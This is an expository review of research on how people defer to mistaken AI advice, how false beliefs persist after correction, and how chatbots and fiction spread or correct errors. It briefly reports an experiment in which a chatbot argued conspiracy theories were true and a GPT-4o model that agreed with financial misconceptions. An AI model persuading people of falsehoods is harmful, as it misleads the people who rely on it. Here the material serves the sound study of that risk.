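In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 adults without professional training, recruited online, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise counted as effective if, for example, it mentioned the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first completed a short training module.

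Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with GPT-4's advice, which came with or without an explanation. The advice was wrong for four of every 20 responses. The table shows how often people made the wrong judgement, averaged over the different forms of advice.

| Responses | Tutors | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, advice hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 69.6% | 79.6% |
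| AI right, advice hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, advice shown | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 points and the other adults' by 26. But the tutors also benefited less from correct advice, which lowered their error rate by 7 points, compared with 11.5 for the others. The tutors seem to have followed the AI less in general, without being much better at telling when it was wrong.

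Following the AI's advice helped because the AI was usually right. With advice, the other adults judged about 75.5% of the responses correctly and the tutors about 71.6%. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time and each group had reacted to its advice as it did here, the tutors would have judged more responses correctly than the other adults.

In *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, a later summary of his dissertation, Chen calls this a paradox of expertise and suggests that the tutors' deep knowledge led them to override correct advice. This is doubtful because the tutors did no better than the other adults without AI (69.6% correct compared with 71.4%). The tutors were also much younger, 22 on average compared with 39, which could have affected how they treated the AI. The difference in how much the two groups gained from AI was not statistically significant.

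The two "advice hidden" rows of the table also show that the responses the AI misjudged were hard for people. Without advice, both groups got about half of them wrong, twice the rate for the other responses. If this is common, people will often encounter an AI's errors where their own knowledge is weakest.

### Lay people, medical students and physicians

In medicine, the differences between experts and novices are larger. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 people without medical training each judge whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Without AI, they were right about 70% of the time. They also saw predictions from an AI that was right about ten of the 12 photographs.

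About a quarter of the participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14.6. Among others who also read a language model's explanation, correct predictions raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong ones lowered it by 21.1. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

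For example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation included the observation that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is one of the signs doctors look for, along with irregular borders, several colours and a large diameter, but harmless moles can have these features too. A person who knew only the list of signs could have checked the explanation against it and found that it matched.

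The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. The physicians' accuracy held up even when the AI convincingly explained a wrong answer, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another that the AI suggested would have been misled without lowering the accuracy score. Xu and colleagues warn that the results for physicians and lay people aren't directly comparable.

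The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to make a fairer comparison. According to Columbia DBMI, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. This is the best evidence that expertise in a subject protects people from an AI's errors, although physicians and students also differ in other ways, such as age and confidence.

Skill seems to have mattered within groups as well. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news report on the study, that the people who deferred to the AI most did worst without it. Xu attributes the difference between clinicians and lay people to how they use an explanation. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against it, while a lay person may use the same reasons to form an opinion.

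If this is right, experts should lose some of their protection when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to make a diagnosis either before or after seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its prediction first. In the abstract of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, the researchers write more cautiously that seeing the prediction first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

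### Feeling knowledgeable

People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to who will resist a false explanation, though they are much easier to collect than test results. In the experiment with news headlines, Danry and colleagues asked participants to rate their knowledge of each topic. The table shows how belief in the headlines varied with these ratings. Coefficients are in points on the five-point belief scale per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge.

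| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate label | −0.11 (p = .001) | 0.44 (p < .0001) |
| False label | −0.05 (p = .54) | 0.02 (p = .86) |
| False label with explanation | 0.18 (p = .02) | −0.19 (p = .19) |

Self-rated knowledge was associated with less belief in false headlines and more belief in true ones only when the AI was right. When the AI gave a false label, there was no clear relation. When it gave a false explanation, people who felt knowledgeable were, if anything, more inclined to believe false headlines.

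Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But the coefficients for false feedback are probably interaction terms, like the ones they report for the labels, and so describe differences from other conditions. If so, people who felt knowledgeable may have lost their usual advantage without doing worse than everyone else. Cause and effect could also be reversed if participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, since a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

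Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar pattern among 199 people who answered six difficult factual questions. A chatbot gave each participant right answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three, and participants could look things up anywhere. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in self-rated familiarity with the topic was associated with about 36% lower odds of answering correctly. In this study, participants definitely rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

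Neither experiment included a test of what people knew about the topics. The results therefore don't contradict those from the mathematics and skin experiments, where researchers measured performance.

### Reasoning skill and experience with AI

Good reasoning might help people find mistakes in subjects they don't know, but the evidence is mixed. Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting first answer. Scores had no significant relation to how much false labels or false explanations changed participants' beliefs. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, people with lower reasoning scores accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

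The tasks may explain the difference. Anyone who thinks carefully can work out the price of the pen from the numbers in the question, but judging whether a news headline is true requires knowing the facts. Many half-true explanations, such as the one about medians, also require that knowledge.

Experience with AI is harder to assess because researchers measure it in different ways. In the statistics study, people who had used chatbots more reported more errors. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of seven items related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in this rating was associated with about 50% higher odds of answering correctly. But people with higher ratings were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answer. Each question had four options, so someone could reject the chatbot's answer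 and still choose another wrong one. Understanding AI may have helped people find the right answer more than it helped them notice the chatbot's error.

Among the engineering students, those who used AI more were worse at judging its solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Those who felt more confident about detecting errors also tended to be worse, though this could be chance (p = .066). The students made only 22 mistakes, and 16 of them were rejections of correct solutions. The correlation with AI use therefore mostly concerns students who doubted the AI when they shouldn't have, and it doesn't show that heavy users had become gullible.

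Using chatbots often may also have two opposing effects. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, frequent users understood more about AI but also trusted chatbots more. When the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of trust roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with it. People who trusted chatbots were also less likely to consult ordinary websites. Consulting these sites was largely a matter of habit, as 82 participants did so for all six questions and 63 never did.

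When the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more websites were no more likely to answer correctly. The researchers deliberately chose questions with misleading search results, so checking websites may work better for ordinary coursework. Still, a beginner who checks has to judge which source to believe, and that can also take some knowledge of the subject.

### Learning the basics first

Because beginners lost more, Li provisionally suggests that teachers might keep chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introduce the chatbots later, such as when students are preparing for a test. Her experiment didn't test this approach. Participants already differed in what they knew, and those who knew more may also have been better at studying or more confident.

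Testing the advice would require randomly assigning some beginners to learn the basics before they use the chatbot, and none of the experiments described so far did this. In several of them, everyone received some instruction first, and many people still accepted errors. The adults in the tutoring study had just read guidelines and examples of effective praise, yet they misjudged about 80% of the responses on which the AI gave them wrong advice. In the tissue-sample experiment by Vicente and colleagues, participants had shown that they could apply the correct rule, but they often made the AI's mistake even after they no longer had its help.

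We can't tell from these results whether the instruction helped, because there was no uninstructed group for comparison, and people with no instruction might have done even worse. But the results do show that a short introduction doesn't reliably protect people from errors.

Knowing the basics probably helps more when they cover the point that the chatbot gets wrong. A student who has learned the difference between nominal and ordinal variables has a good chance of noticing that "groups have no order" is false, but one who has learned only how to calculate a mean, a median and a mode does not, though both could fairly say that they had learned the basics. Incomplete basics can also make a wrong explanation look better, as the example of the harmless mole shows.

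A related piece of advice, to work out an answer before looking at the AI's, has better experimental support. The skin experiment tested this with random assignment, although the participants were making diagnoses, not studying for a later test. Chen's dissertation includes a study of 148 students in a mathematics course who could use both a chatbot and a tool that commented on proofs they had already written. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on exams, even after adjusting for earlier performance, but those who used the proof tool more did not. The students chose how much to use each one, so those who were struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. Chen doesn't report how often either tool made errors.

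An experiment could give half of a group of beginners a short lesson on the basics from a reliable source, and the other half the same amount of extra time with the chatbot. The chatbot would make some errors that contradicted the lesson and others on points the lesson didn't cover. If prior knowledge helps people notice errors that conflict with it, the lesson should mainly help them catch the first kind. If the lesson also makes people more confident or more careful in general, they should catch more of both kinds. A delayed test without the chatbot would show whether the learners who caught the errors also ended up with fewer false beliefs.

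Such an experiment would also have to measure what learners lose by following the advice. They would have to do without the chatbot when a subject is new to them, which is when they most want explanations. A student with a good textbook or a teacher who has time to answer questions may lose little, but someone studying alone may have no other way to get an answer to a question about the basics.

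## Correcting a false belief and the time it takes

Learners can keep reasoning from a wrong explanation after someone has clearly corrected it, often even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Most experiments on it use short news stories in which the reported cause of an event turns out to be false.

The best-known story in this research is about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) used a version of it in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* Their 365 participants read twelve short messages from a fictional news outlet, one at a time, and could not go back. One message blamed the fire on carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders. Three of the four groups later read that there had been no paint or gas cylinders in the building.

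Participants then typed answers to seven questions about facts in the report, such as where the warehouse was, and seven that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted how many answers to the inference questions stated or strongly implied that the paint and gas had played a part.

To measure the continued influence effect, researchers also need a group that never hears the false cause. The effect is the difference between how often this group mentions the false cause and how often people who read a correction mention it. People who read a correction usually mention the false cause less often than people who read no correction, but more often than people who never heard it.

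Connor Desai and Reimers left out that last group because they were testing whether a correction works better if it explains how the error arose. Some participants read only that the claim was false. A second group also read that someone had lied, and a third that someone had made an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but there was no sign that adding an explanation made a correction work better. A second experiment with a story about a van crash gave the same result. The equivalent explanation for a student would be that "groups have no order" got into the reply because chatbots sometimes hallucinate.

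### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected. Suppose people read that paint caused a fire, and later read that it didn't. According to the model-updating account, they build a mental model of what happened and why as they read. Removing the paint from the model leaves the fire unexplained, and people often revise the model only in part. According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and its correction. When asked about the fire, they think of the paint automatically, but remembering the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

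Both accounts could be true at once. Benny, the pupil who wrote that .3 + .4 was .07, fits either. He may never have connected his lessons on fractions to his rule for decimals, or seeing two decimal points may have brought the old rule to mind before the new one.

Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the accounts against each other in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in a river. One man in the story said a pharmaceutical company had dumped toxic waste. Another later said there was no evidence for this and that the company had complied with all standards. Each man was either a credible journalist or a blogger with a record of getting things wrong.

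Some participants learned who each man was just before reading his statement, and the rest found out afterwards. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about the situation that measured how much they relied on the story about the company. About 45 minutes later, they rated claims, including one that the company should take responsibility.

If people reason from a model they build while reading, a source's credibility should matter only if they know it at that point. If the problem is retrieval, credibility should also matter when people learn it later, but before the final ratings. The results supported the model-updating account. People who knew the sources in advance believed the accusation more if it came from a journalist, and gave it up more readily if a journalist withdrew it. For people who learned about the sources afterwards, credibility made no detectable difference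 to the final ratings.

This is good evidence against an explanation based on retrieval alone, but participants who learned late that the accuser was an unreliable blogger may have forgotten that, or forgotten which man he was, 45 minutes later. The researchers checked that participants found the journalists more credible, but they showed the descriptions again when they did so, so the check doesn't show what participants remembered while judging the company.

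Hey and colleagues also found that what people thought straight after the retraction predicted their final ratings (a correlation of .57). This correlation is less informative because both sets of questions largely measure the same belief. The credibility of the man who withdrew the accusation also affected the final ratings beyond what those earlier beliefs explained, which the model-updating account doesn't predict.

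For people who learn from chatbots, the timing of a warning may matter most. If the result carries over, finding out next month that a chatbot is often wrong won't undo what someone learned from it today. A warning in advance has a better chance of working, and Vicente and Matute tested warnings of that kind. People in the waterworks experiment also believed an accuser they knew nothing about as readily as they believed the credible journalist.

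The other recent test is less favourable to the model-updating account. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students who read twelve pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article said that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second either left this uncorrected, said that lightning had caused the fire, or reminded readers of the earlier report and then said that lightning was the cause. The students then rated statements that made more sense if the first report was true, for example that the government should spend more on preventing arson. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with a correction and 0.49 with a correction and a reminder.

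Wong and colleagues also measured working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once. People with better working memory didn't benefit more from corrections, and the researchers count this as evidence against the view that corrections fail because people can't fit the new information together with the old. But the working-memory tests were unreliable. Scores on the two halves of each test agreed only weakly (.31 and .35), so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Better readers did benefit more from corrections, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in revising a mental model of the text.

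### What makes a correction work

A correction that offers a new cause usually works better than one that only denies the old cause. Hey and colleagues attribute this to a gap in people's mental model. If a correction only denies that the company killed the fish, people have no explanation for the deaths. They find an incomplete story uncomfortable, so they keep blaming the company. If the correction blames a natural virus instead, they no longer need the company to explain the deaths. For the same reason, the student who believes that categorical variables have no median needs a new rule as well as a denial.

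A replacement explanation doesn't always remove the whole effect of a false one. The students in the eye-movement study learned what had really started the fire, yet their average score fell by less than a third. Some of the remaining 0.49 probably didn't come from the false report, since a person who fully accepts that lightning started this fire may still want more spending to combat arson. The study had no group that had never read about arson, so Wong and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the remaining score the false report had caused.

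The false claims in these stories also differ from most of what students learn because each concerns a single event. A misconception applies to any number of cases, and could be harder to give up because more conclusions depend on it. But students can test a rule about medians by sorting eleven health ratings and finding the middle one, while they can't test a claim about a fictional fire.

Teachers sometimes worry that repeating a false claim to correct it will make it more familiar, and so more believable. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this with claims that people had never heard before, where the effect seemed most likely (*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*). In three experiments with 1,718 people, some participants saw a false claim only in a brief fact-check that labelled it false. When tested up to a week later, they generally believed the claim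 no more strongly than people who had never seen it. The results varied somewhat between experiments, but overall they were strong evidence against the effect.

Repeating the false claim in the correction may even help. In the eye-movement study, students recalled that the reported cause had changed in 53% of cases when the correction included a reminder of the false claim, and in 32% when it didn't. A reminder makes the conflict between the two claims explicit. The student with the false rule would hear "you may have read that categorical variables have no median" before hearing the correct rule.

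Whether a correction states the false claim or the fact first seems to matter little. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared different orders in four experiments on topics such as climate change and vaccines, and found none that was consistently better. They also note that earlier studies favoured corrections that explain why a claim is false over those that only label it false.

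Errors can be easier to correct when people are confident in them. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, recorded how confident they were in each answer, and then gave them the correct answers. On a later test, people were more likely to get a question right if they had been confident in their original wrong answer. The researchers called this hypercorrection. A common explanation is that people pay more attention when the correct answer surprises them.

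These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments correct and test people differently. In hypercorrection experiments, people are given the right answer to replace the wrong one and later face the same question. In the fire and waterworks stories, they are often given only a denial and then have to draw new inferences. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that hypercorrection was still present after a week, but that people who had forgotten the correct answer tended to return to the errors they had been most confident about.

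Hypercorrection is encouraging for anyone who has learned something false from a fluent explanation, because the confidence they gained from it may help a correction stick. But the researchers in these experiments corrected every wrong answer, and a confident student working alone has little reason to look for a correction.

### AI as a source of corrections

One experiment comes close to measuring how well people unlearn a falsehood an AI has told them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued to some of them that the theory was true, and their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers next told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one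 by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

So people can give up a belief that an AI has just taught them, at least when the correction is this thorough. But the conditions were close to ideal. Participants had held the belief for only minutes, so they had hardly had time to base anything else on it. The researchers told them about the error, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. The researchers also didn't test later whether the belief came back.

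Corbett and Tangen (2025) followed people for two months in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, though the false beliefs they studied did not come from AI. They asked 375 adults to rate their belief in 16 common psychology myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Some participants then discussed the myth they believed most strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to correct it. Others read a textbook-style passage about their myth, and the rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The table shows average belief in participants' most strongly believed myths, from 0 to 100, among people who completed every stage.

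| Group | Before | Straight after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective AI conversation | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After two months, belief in the myth had fallen by 34 points among people who had discussed it with the AI and by 14 points among people who had discussed something else. Belief could fall without a correction because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to come down when people answer again. The correction's lasting effect was therefore about 20 points, and most participants were still far from rejecting the myth.

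At two months, the AI's estimated lead over the textbook passage was 8 points, down from 12 at ten days, and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 point in favour of the passage to 17 in favour of the AI, so the lead may have faded or hardly changed, though Corbett and Tangen describe the two groups as converging. The AI also challenged the myth directly while the passage addressed it indirectly, so the comparison isn't purely between conversation and text.

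Correcting one myth had no detectable effect on belief in the other 15. The myths were separate claims, so there was no particular reason to expect that correcting one would weaken belief in the others. Conspiracy theories may be more closely linked. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that one to two months after discussing one theory with a corrective AI, people believed other theories less, but only in some of the analyses.

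#### Conversations that don't try to correct

The AI in these experiments had instructions to change a specific false belief. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) examined what happens without such instructions. In their second experiment, people rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions about personal finance from −100 to 100. Each person then worked on the one they agreed with most, and the analysis included 721 participants in four groups. For one group, GPT-4o tried to correct the misconception. For another, it discussed the misconception without trying to correct it. A third group wrote their own reasons for believing it, and a fourth defined financial terms.

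The corrective chatbot lowered belief in the misconception by about 49 points compared with the group that defined terms. Discussing the misconception with an AI that didn't try to correct it made no significant difference to average belief, but it did increase what Ross and colleagues call entrenchment, where a person moves at least 5 points further towards the misconception. This happened to 10.8% of the people who defined terms, about 20% of those who wrote down their own reasons, and 27.6% of those who had the discussion.

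If more people moved towards the misconception while the average stayed about the same, others must have moved away from it. The discussions seem to have pushed people in both directions, perhaps partly because GPT-4o's own position was inconsistent. When the researchers asked it five times how far it agreed with each misconception, its answers varied, and for several misconceptions the average answer was agreement. A newer model might identify more of them as false.

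The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of trying to correct someone. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the two AI groups also differed in how much discussion they had. The researchers also excluded people who sent too few relevant messages, but only from the corrective group. They kept 76% of that group and 99% of the other AI group, so the 49-point figure may be somewhat too high.

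Still, a student with a misconception is more likely to have the second kind of conversation. Someone who believes the rule about medians has no reason to ask a chatbot to correct it. They will ask for help with the next exercise, and may mention the rule in passing.

In an earlier experiment by Ross and colleagues, corrected beliefs mostly moved towards the middle of the scale rather than into disagreement. The effect was still there ten days later. The researchers take this as a sign that people were correcting their beliefs and not just giving in to the chatbot. It could also mean that people had only partly replaced the misconception, losing confidence in it without accepting the truth.

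#### Corrected by the AI, but no better at noticing

Even a reliable AI that corrects people's false beliefs may not help them notice the next one. The four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* followed 67 people who judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In three sessions two weeks apart, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

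When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations with the chatbot, and their accuracy was about 21 points higher with the chatbot than before using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, which people increasingly took for real.

At the start of each session, before people had used the AI, accuracy fell by less, with a drop of 6.8 points from the first session to the last (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Much of the larger decline may therefore have come from tiredness or from relying on the AI a few minutes earlier. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that the AI caused either decline, but after four weeks of accurate corrections, people showed no visible improvement in what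 they could do alone.

### How long unlearning takes

No one seems to have directly measured how long people take to unlearn something false they learned from an AI. Researchers have timed parts of the process, but mostly with other kinds of error.

In the eye-movement study, corrections added no more than about 10 seconds of reading time. Students spent about 23 seconds on a second article without a correction, 30 seconds on one with a correction, and 33 seconds on one that also included a reminder. The corrected articles were longer, and students read all three versions at roughly the same speed, so most of the extra time went on the extra words.

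Working out why an answer is wrong takes minutes. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) measured this in *Turning Errors into Successes*, an experiment with 400 adults who practised writing equations for fences. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants got the correct equation, a general explanation, a general explanation with comments on their own mistake, or a conversation with an AI tutor. The tutor asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if participants were still stuck after six replies.

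One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 and later explained that the gate meant one side needed no fence. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, then how the gate would change it, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. After the third question, the participant found the correct equation. A general explanation might have given the correct equation without revealing that the participant had confused a gap in a side with a missing side.

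People with the tutor spent an average of 13.3 minutes on the three practice problems, compared with 6.8 to 7.3 minutes in the other groups. They made 206 errors and corrected 131 (64%) during the conversations. If all the extra time went on errors, the tutor added about three minutes for each error, or nearly five for each corrected error. This slightly overstates the time per error, because people also talked briefly with the tutor after a correct answer.

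The extra time brought a modest improvement. On an immediate test, people who used the tutor scored 9 percentage points higher than those who read explanations on questions like the ones they had practised (p = .048), but no better on other questions. They also found the session less frustrating and less effortful, even though it took almost twice as long, so time is an imperfect measure of how demanding a correction is for the learner.

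*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), describes a much larger experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students who practised mathematics on a computer. After a mistake, students with AI support needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer but spent more time on each question where they received it. Whether the AI made errors easier to correct may therefore depend on whether a researcher counts attempts or minutes per question. On a test a week later, the most promising results came from students who had AI support and also had to master each exercise before moving on, but even these gains were only marginally significant.

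Learners in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment spent extra time on faulty feedback. This finding is closer to the subject because the errors came from an AI, but it isn't clear how much of the extra time they spent correcting those errors.

None of these figures includes all the time it takes to unlearn a falsehood. In both tutoring experiments, the software had the right answer and detected each mistake at once, so learners spent no time noticing it. The mistakes were also new, so learners had not yet relied on them in essays, exam revision or later topics. A student who discovers in May that a rule learned in February was false has to find the work that relied on it before correcting any of it, which could take far longer than five minutes.

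### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how these costs could add up. Suppose a student reads 100 explanations from a chatbot and each saves 20 minutes compared with working from a textbook. Ten of them are half-true, and each of these leaves the student with a false belief. Unlearning one takes 120 minutes, including the time needed to trace and redo earlier work. The net saving is then:

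> net saving = N × (s − e × d × c)

Here N is the number of explanations, s is the time each one saves, e is the share that are half-true, d is the share of those that the student notices, and c is the time it takes to unlearn a half-true one. Only s comes from a plausible guess about ordinary study, and nobody has measured c.

If the student notices all ten errors, unlearning them takes 1,200 of the 2,000 minutes saved. If the student notices only 15% of them, the rate at which learners correctly reported errors in the statistics study, unlearning takes 180 minutes.

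| Errors noticed | Minutes spent unlearning | Net minutes saved | False beliefs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 800 | 0 |
| 50% | 600 | 1,400 | 5 |
| 15% | 180 | 1,820 | 8.5 |

The student who notices the fewest errors appears to save the most time, but only because the calculation doesn't account for the 8.5 false beliefs that remain on average. A survey of how much time students lost to a chatbot's errors would have the same flaw, because students can't report time lost to errors they haven't noticed. A low figure could mean that the errors were rare, easy to correct, or unnoticed.

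The break-even error rate is the share of half-true explanations at which the time lost equals the time saved. Setting the net saving to zero gives e = s / (d × c). If the student notices every error, this is 20/120, or about 17%. If the student notices only 15% of errors, the formula gives 111%, so no possible error rate reaches break-even. Even if all 100 explanations were half-true, the student would seem to save 200 minutes but would still hold 85 false beliefs.

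The answer also depends heavily on how long each error takes to unlearn. With an error rate of 10%, the chatbot neither saves nor loses time for the student who notices everything if each error takes 200 minutes to unlearn. If each takes five minutes, as in the experiment with the fences, ten errors take less than an hour to unlearn and the chatbot saves time at any error rate.

The leftover false beliefs may also take time to correct later. If the student eventually discovers the other 8.5 and each takes 120 minutes to unlearn, the total saving falls back to 800 minutes. But beliefs discovered late may take longer to unlearn, since more work will depend on them by then. If each takes more than about 214 minutes, the student would have saved time by using the textbook from the start.

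Catching errors early avoids most of this. Suppose the student spends two minutes checking each explanation, catches every error, and needs five minutes to correct each one. Checking takes 200 minutes and correcting takes 50, so the student still saves 1,750 minutes and is left with no false beliefs. That is only 70 minutes less than the apparent saving of the student who noticed 15% of the errors. The weakest assumption is that a two-minute check catches every error, which is least likely when the student is a beginner.

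## Learning from people and books that are sometimes wrong

Learners met half-true explanations in stories, films, textbooks and lessons long before chatbots existed. Psychologists have found that readers pick up false facts from fiction even when they already know the correct ones, and that telling them to be careful usually isn't enough to prevent this. People are better at deciding whom to believe, and four-year-olds already prefer a speaker who has been right before. It is less clear whether errors are harder to resist when they come from an AI, because few experiments have compared AI directly with people or books.

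### False facts from stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories whose characters mention facts about the real world. Each fact appeared in a true, false or neutral version. In an example from Houts (2021), *Facts from Fiction*, a character in the true version has crossed the Pacific, the largest ocean in the world. The false version names the Atlantic instead, and the neutral version mentions only "the largest ocean in the world". After a short unrelated task, everyone took a general-knowledge test. People who had read the false version gave the false answer more often, and the right answer less often, than people who had read the neutral one.

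Reading the stories repeatedly made the effect stronger. People knew they were using the stories to answer the questions, yet reading a fact also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave unless they had read them in a story. If the same happens with chatbots, a false belief would be harder to trace, because a student who thinks they have always known a rule has no reason to look for it in past chats.

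*Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio, Barber and colleagues, 2013) tested whether knowing the right answer protects people from picking up errors in stories. A quiz two weeks before the stories established which facts each participant knew. Participants still reproduced errors from the stories on questions they had answered correctly in the quiz, even those they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts people had known as for facts they hadn't.

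Knowledge can still help people answer correctly. Suppose that after a neutral story, 2% of the people who had known the answer wrongly say "the Atlantic", as do 10% of those who hadn't. If the false story raises both figures by 20 points, it affects both groups equally. But up to 78% of the first group can still answer correctly, while most of the second group can't because they never knew the answer.

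*Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) gives a more favourable picture of what knowledge can do. Its 24 participants answered questions, received feedback that was sometimes false, and later answered the questions again.

| First answer | Feedback | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 99% |
| Right | False | 69% |
| Wrong | True | 56% |
| Wrong | False | 2% |

People who had first been right and then read something false did at least as well as people who had first been wrong and then read the truth. False feedback still lowered their scores by about 30 points. One possible reason for the difference from the story experiments is that feedback directly follows a person's own answer, so a conflict is easy to see, while a false fact in a story appears as a passing detail. A chatbot's explanation may contradict an answer the student has just typed, or it may mention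 a false rule while explaining something else.

Readers also miss errors they know enough to catch. In the original study of the Moses illusion, researchers asked participants how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. 80% didn't notice the error, although they knew it was Noah and had been warned that some questions contained an error. According to Fazio's article for The Conversation, people accept information that is close enough to the truth. They notice the error when the question names Nixon instead, and in the story experiments they may accept that Saturn is the largest planet, but not that Pluto is.

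Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Biology graduate students sometimes try to answer a question about the "two atoms of helium" in water, but less often than history students do, and the reverse is true for questions about history. When Fazio and her colleagues had readers check a story for errors sentence by sentence, the readers caught about 30% of the errors, fewer than half of the 70% or more that they knew enough to catch.

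The rule that groups have no order is more like the Saturn example than the Pluto one. It is true of eye colours, blood groups and most other examples that come to mind first.

### What protects readers

Most of these stories contained isolated facts. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) used broader claims, such as whether seat belts save lives, and had the characters give reasons for them. A character might claim that seat belts were harmful because a belt could trap someone who needed to get out of a car. This is closer to a half-true explanation, because the reason is possible but the conclusion is false.

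Twenty-eight students read a 19-page story that included 16 such claims, half of them false. They then judged whether statements about the same topics were true in everyday life. They were wrong about 29% of the statements on topics where the story's claim was false, and 15% where it was true. Other students, who had read an unrelated detective story, were wrong 14% of the time. The false claims roughly doubled the error rate, while the true claims made little difference, probably because students already believed them. In a survey beforehand, 92% of answers had favoured the true version.

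Rapp and colleagues then asked another 28 students to correct the story in pencil as they read. The gap between false and true claims shrank from 15 points to 4. Comparing the two groups directly gave only mixed statistical support for this reduction, but the researchers conclude from all four experiments that correcting a text substantially reduces its influence. On average, the students edited about half of the false claims. Afterwards they were wrong about 11% of the claims they had edited and 26% of those they had missed. Some of that difference must come from prior knowledge, since students were more likely to edit a claim they already knew to be false.

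Weaker measures have mostly failed. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that neither a warning about errors nor simpler prose made readers rely less on the stories. Stories written for eleven-year-olds left student readers with more attention to spare, but they didn't use it to find mistakes. This is relevant to fluent chatbots because it suggests that easier reading doesn't by itself make errors easier to see. People learned more of the errors when the researchers slowed down a recording of the stories or printed the critical information in red.

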